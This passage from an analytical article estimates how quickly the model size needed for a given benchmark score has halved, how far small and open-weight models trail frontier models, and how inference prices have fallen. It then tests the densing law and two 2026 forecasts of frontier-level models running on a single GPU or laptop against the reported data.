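No gpt-oss model is among the top twelve entries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) tracks the best closed model on the same scale, so we can use it to date these scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 323 in early June 2026, so the frontier must have passed Nanbeige4.3-33B's score of 306 by then. Nanbeige4.3-33B came out in late October, at least 4.5 months behind. If the frontier passed 306 no earlier than GPT-5.4's release, the gap was at most about 8 months.

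A card that can hold a model's weights may not have enough memory left for the model to reach its top score. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the model generates 158,000 tokens per task, and Qwen3.8 27B generates 110,000. Epoch AI's original calculation allowed for 8,000. By the cache formula, an RTX 5090 holding the 4-bit weights of Nanbeige4.3-33B has room for about 113,000 tokens. A long task could exceed that, unless the model spreads its tokens over several steps or the user compresses the cache further.

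Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 points lower at low effort, where its answers are shorter. The frontier took 84 days to rise from 323 to 337, and at that pace a 20-point gain takes about four months. Someone who needs the shorter answers therefore has to accept a level of performance about four months older.

The ranking also gives a new estimate of the halving time. K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, scores higher than Gemma 4 31B with less than a quarter of the parameters. It was available by early December, when Artificial Analysis compared it with other models in *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). The parameter count needed for Gemma 4 31B's score therefore halved 2.1 times in at most eight months, or at least once every 3.8 months. However, Gemma 4 31B wasn't the smallest model at its level, because Qwen3.5 27B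 beat it on the Intelligence Index in April. Starting from 27 billion parameters gives a halving time of about 4.1 months. This estimate relies on one pair of models, and the newer one writes very long answers, but it suggests that the required size was still falling quickly in 2026.

### Open-weight models of any size

Comparing frontier models with open-weight models of any size shows how much of the wait comes from the card and how much from open-weight developers being behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, using its Capabilities Index and models going back to January 2023. The gap closed for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

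In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged 4 months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the frontier was not significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher than the frontier would raise the average to 6 months. The choice of rule therefore changes the estimate by more than the increase from 3 to 4 months, which is well within the margin of error.

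Other tests give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares models on a cybersecurity version of the index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI found a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

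Some of the variation probably comes from whether developers could see the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If small models follow the same pattern, which seems likely, a lag measured on public benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro understates the lag on unfamiliar work by several months.

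Raschka's estimate from December 3, 2026, also shows that a lag depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 on the Progress Index. It was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Measuring only at release gives the shortest figure, while Epoch AI's daily average also counts the days between releases.

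The lag at release has shown no steady decline either. Raschka calculates a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 in 2025, and, in 2026, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had predicted that the gap would close on the day Raschka made this calculation.

On that day, the best open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters were at least 177 days behind the frontier, or about 270 days if Qwen3.8 27B matches GPT-5.4. Requiring the model to fit on one card therefore added three to six months to the three-month lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

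## Extrapolating a measured rate and checking the forecast

One formula turns a halving time into a forecast:

**N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h)**

N₀ is the size of the smallest model that reaches a given score today, h is the halving time in months, and N(t) is the size needed t months from now.

The arithmetic is the easy part. Other people also need to be able to tell later whether the forecast came true, so it should state in advance:

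1. the benchmark, the score, and who runs the test
2. the starting model, after a check that no smaller one had the same score
3. which parameters count
4. the limits on answer length and tools
5. the date
6. a range of sizes, calculated from a range of halving times

The third item matters more than it used to. OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B around the start of December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, the model has 15 billion parameters in total but uses only 2.77 billion per token. Embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, create a similar gap in small models. Nanbeige lists the base version of Gemma 4 E4B at 8 billion parameters with them and 4 billion without.

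### The densing law after April 2025

The data behind the later version of the densing law end in April 2025, the month Alibaba released Qwen3-32B. In Epoch AI's data, that model has 33 billion parameters and scores 66.8% on GPQA-Diamond and 79.8% on MMLU-Pro. The law's halving time of 3.5 months implies 5.7 halvings in the 20 months to the end of December 2026, a 52-fold reduction. A model with about 0.63 billion parameters should then match Qwen3-32B. (For early December, the same sum gives 0.74 billion.)

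A fair test of the forecast also needs its range, so the next table uses the published rate, the slower rate found by starting the record with Chinchilla, and the rough one-standard-error range based on other technologies.

| Halving time | Reduction in 20 months | Predicted size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 months | 415-fold | 0.08 billion |
| 3.5 months | 52-fold | 0.63 billion |
| 5.5 months | 12-fold | 2.7 billion |
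| 7.3 months | 6.7-fold | 4.9 billion |

The central prediction has almost certainly failed. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B*, a copy of Alibaba's model card, lists Qwen3.5-0.8B at 42.3% on MMLU-Pro and 11.9% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond score is worse than guessing, probably because many responses didn't give a usable answer letter. That model dates from March 2026, so a newer one could be better. But the top four models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* are K2 Horizon 3.7B, MiniCPM5-2B, LFM3-1.7B and Qwen3 4B 2507. Qwen3 4B 2507 misses both thresholds, with 65.8% on GPQA-Diamond and 74.0% on MMLU-Pro. A model with 0.7 billion parameters that passed both would very likely rank above it, but no model that small does.

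Models of around 4 billion parameters do much better. LLM Reference's *Nanbeige4 3B* gives that model 82.2% on GPQA-Diamond, and its reasoning version is dated November 2025. The "3B" leaves out some of the parameters, as Featherless' *Nanbeige/Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) puts its successor, which has the same base, at 4.1 billion. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen reports 79.1% for Qwen3.5-4B, just short of the threshold, and 82.5% for Qwen3.5-9B.

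| Threshold | Small model that passes | Size | Halving time at its release | If nothing smaller has passed by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond, 66.8% | Nanbeige4-3B | 4.1 billion | 2.3 months | 6.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro, 79.8% | Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 5.4 months | 10.2 months |

The fourth column counts time only up to the latest record, which makes the rate look faster. The last column also counts the time since then and assumes that no smaller model has passed, which may be wrong. LFM3-1.7B could plausibly pass the GPQA-Diamond threshold, because it ranks just above Qwen3 4B 2507, which misses by only one point. If it does, the halving time on GPQA-Diamond is 4.5 months. That is about the most favorable reading of the evidence, and the decline is still slower than the law's rate.

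If Qwen3.5-4B had scored less than a percentage point higher on MMLU-Pro, reaching 79.8%, the halving time at its release would have been 3.4 months instead of 5.4. Drawing a line between the two Qwen3.5 models, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a required size of about 4.7 billion parameters and a halving time of 3.6 months.

So the law's forecast was roughly right in March 2026, when it implied that a model with 4.4 billion parameters should match Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-4B came within a point of Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro and scored well above it on GPQA-Diamond, with 76.2% in the version of the model card that Mirai reprints. The law then predicted a further sixfold reduction over the next nine months, and actual progress seems to have been slower.

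One reason may be that very small models improve more slowly. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the Qwen3.5 models with their predecessors of similar size on its Intelligence Index:

| New model | Predecessor's score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 18 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 13 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 6.5 | 9 |

The new 4-billion-parameter model beats the old 8-billion one by ten points, but the new 2-billion model is two points behind the old 4-billion one. A rate measured between 30 billion and 4 billion parameters may therefore not hold down to 0.6 billion. The limits on storing facts would also affect the smallest models first.

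### How much the test can tell

Xiao and colleagues fitted the law to base models on five older benchmarks, while this test uses reasoning models on two newer ones. It therefore tests the common practice of using the law to forecast current models and benchmarks more than it tests the law itself. The law is also about the highest density among models of any size. It could hold even if the densest model of 2026 had 30 billion parameters and nobody had built an equally good one with 0.6 billion.

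Starting from Qwen3-32B makes the test easier to pass on GPQA-Diamond. One day after that model, Microsoft released Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, which has 15 billion parameters and scores 68.9% in Epoch AI's data. From Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, the law implies 0.29 billion parameters by the end of 2026. The halving time to Nanbeige4-3B rises from 2.3 months to 3.7, or from 6.4 to 10.3 if no smaller model has passed since.

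Longer answers also account for part of the reduction in size. All four small Qwen3.5 models generated more than 230 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' figures for Qwen3.5 27B imply that it generated about 100 million.

The scores also come from different testers. Qwen's model card lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI's data lists it at 62%, though their MMLU-Pro scores for the model are within a point of each other. If Qwen3.5-4B's GPQA-Diamond score were inflated by the same 9.5 points, its true score would be 66.7%, almost exactly the threshold.

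A later Nanbeige model shows how wide such gaps can get. In July 2026, Nanbeige reported that Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 87.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI lists 87% for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from a year earlier. In *GPQA复现上出现问题* ("Problem reproducing GPQA"), a user called BShooter reported getting only 70 to 75%. The developers replied that the settings on their model card reproduce the published result. Even 70% passes the 66.8% threshold, so the dispute doesn't affect the test here, but it would matter a great deal for a forecast about matching Grok 4.

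### The 88-day and 266.7-fold figures

The preprint by Xiao and colleagues contains two extrapolations of its own. The first combines denser models with cheaper chips. They cite an estimate that the computing power available at a fixed price doubles every 2.1 years, or 767 days. When two quantities grow exponentially, the growth rates add:

**1 / combined doubling time = 1 / density doubling time + 1 / chip doubling time**

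If density doubles every 99 days, the combined rate is 1/99 + 1/767 doublings per day, so the effective size of the largest model that runs on a chip of fixed price would double every 88 days. With the later version's 107 days, it would double every 94 days. Chips contribute only about a ninth of the combined growth rate, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the density estimate.

Computing power is also the wrong quantity for deciding whether a model fits, because that depends on memory. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows the most expensive MacBook Pro through three generations of chips, from late 2023 to March 2026. Its maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The speed at which the chip reads that memory rose by about half, which makes models run faster but doesn't let larger ones fit. With memory fixed, the doubling time goes back to 99 days, and effective size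 grows 166-fold over two years instead of 314-fold.

The second extrapolation concerns price. Xiao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5, at $20 per million tokens in December 2022, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, at $0.075 in August 2024:

1. 20 / 0.075 = 266.7, which is 8.06 halvings.
2. The two dates are 20 months apart, so the price halved every 2.5 months. (The preprint gives 2.6.)
3. At 99 days per halving, the required parameter count would have fallen about 71-fold in that time.
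4. 266.7 / 71 leaves a factor of nearly 4 for everything else, such as better software, cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

The third step assumes that the densing law is right, so the comparison can't confirm it. Neither company has published the size of its model.

Xiao and colleagues expect the law to hold for "a considerable period" because they think the money and people behind it will keep coming. They add that growth could accelerate if AI systems start to do the research themselves. They give no dates for either prediction, so neither can be checked.

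### What later price estimates add

Newer estimates cover more models, but they disagree widely:

- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiply the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, then estimate how that cost changes over time at a fixed score.
- Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate 13-fold a year for Epoch AI. They track the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks.
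- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a fall of only 0.73 log points a year after adjusting for quality, which is about 2-fold. Per completed task, the price stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens faster than each token got cheaper.

These are equivalent to halving times of 3.6 to 5.2 months, 3.2 months and 11.4 months. Zhu's panel covers 3,208 models from 86 providers, so it probably reflects what a typical seller charges, while the other two follow the best deals. Gundlach and colleagues start in April 2024, after the early price drops.

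The rate also depends on the score. Gundlach and colleagues find a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and a 1.7-fold yearly fall for the lowest. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond fell 725-fold in under 18 months, halving every 1.9 months. Anyone who extrapolates from a recent breakthrough will therefore tend to predict too fast a fall.

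The choice of statistical method can also change the estimated rate. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits three kinds of line to the same coding data and gets halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months. The fits differ in whether they treat the scatter as error in the costs, in the dates, or in both.

Price is only a loose check on parameter count because several other things affect it:

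**price per answer ≈ tokens × 2 × active parameters × cost per operation × markup**

The 13-fold yearly fall in price is compatible with the parameter count halving every 6 months or every 3.5 months. If hardware gets 1.39 times cheaper a year (a doubling every 2.1 years) and the parameter count halves every 6 months, the two together account for a 5.6-fold fall, and other factors have to supply another 2.3-fold. If the parameter count halves every 3.5 months, the two account for a 15-fold fall, and other factors must have raised the price by about 15%, which longer answers could easily do. The price trend also reflects active parameters, not total ones.

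Gundlach and colleagues try to isolate technical progress by looking only at open-weight models, where competition keeps markups low, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They estimate that technical progress is about 3-fold a year. If all of it came from smaller models, the parameter count needed would halve every 7.6 months, but it could be falling faster if answers have also been getting longer.

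### Two forecasts from 2026

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at a mid-2026 conference, Osmantic founder Ahmad Osman (2026) predicted that "GLM 5.2-class intelligence" would run on a single RTX 5090 within about 18 months, in late 2027. He meant a future model of equal ability, not GLM-5.2 itself, which has 744 billion parameters. He cited the densing law in support and called the forecast conservative.

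In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Saagar Pateder expects a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 to run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory by early 2029. He assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about 4 months and that laptops don't improve. This date is for matching Fable 5's benchmark scores, and he expects matching its performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months.

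Neither gives a halving time, but we can calculate one if we assume the starting and ending parameter counts. An RTX 5090 holds about 40 billion parameters by Epoch AI's estimate, or 54 billion with a smaller cache. If the operating system, other software and cache take up half of a 16-gigabyte laptop's memory, the rest holds about 16 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5's size. Pateder treats it as a Mythos-class model, and *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* assumes Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, so the table includes that guess and two smaller ones.

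| Forecast | Starting size | Size that fits | Months | Implied halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Osman | 744 billion | 40 billion | 18 | 4.3 months |
| Osman | 744 billion | 54 billion | 18 | 4.8 months |
| Osman | 173 billion (dense equivalent) | 40 billion | 18 | 8.5 months |
| Pateder | 10 trillion | 16 billion | 32 | 3.4 months |
| Pateder | 3 trillion | 16 billion | 32 | 4.2 months |
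| Pateder | 1 trillion | 16 billion | 32 | 5.4 months |

Most of these rates are a little slower than the densing law and well within the range of the other estimates. But the forecast dates look late compared with the measured lag of 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.2, which Epoch AI dates to June 16, 2026, roughly matched a frontier model from March. Adding the lag to March gives a date between September 2026 and March 2027, rather than late 2027.

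The main reason for the difference is that GLM-5.2, like most frontier models, is probably larger than its score requires, so getting from its 744 billion parameters to 40 billion may take much less time than 4.2 halvings would suggest. Osman's examples show this effect. He says Qwen 3.6-27B beat Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B after two or three months, which would be a halving about every 19 days. He also compares Llama 3.1 405B, from summer 2024, with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models of March 2026. The models in this second comparison are all dense, and the implied halving time is 5.4 months.

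Judged by the Intelligence Index, Osman's forecast came true almost immediately, when Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2. But he didn't name a benchmark, and he puts a lot of weight on whether a model can work inside coding tools, so he could reasonably say the forecast is still open. He also didn't specify a context length. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens, and even a compact cache like that of Nanbeige4.3-33B would need about 100 gibibytes to hold that many, three times the card's memory.

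Pateder's date is later partly because his forecast is for a smaller machine. Going from 40 billion parameters to 16 billion takes 1.3 halvings, or 5 to 8 months at halving times of 3.5 to 6 months. With that added to the lag, a model on such a laptop would match Fable 5's benchmark scores between spring 2027 and early 2028, about a year or more before his date. But the lag may be a poor guide if Fable 5 is much larger than the frontier models of 2025. In early December 2026, six months after Fable 5's release, the best open-weight model with at most 40 billion parameters was still 17 points behind it on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index.
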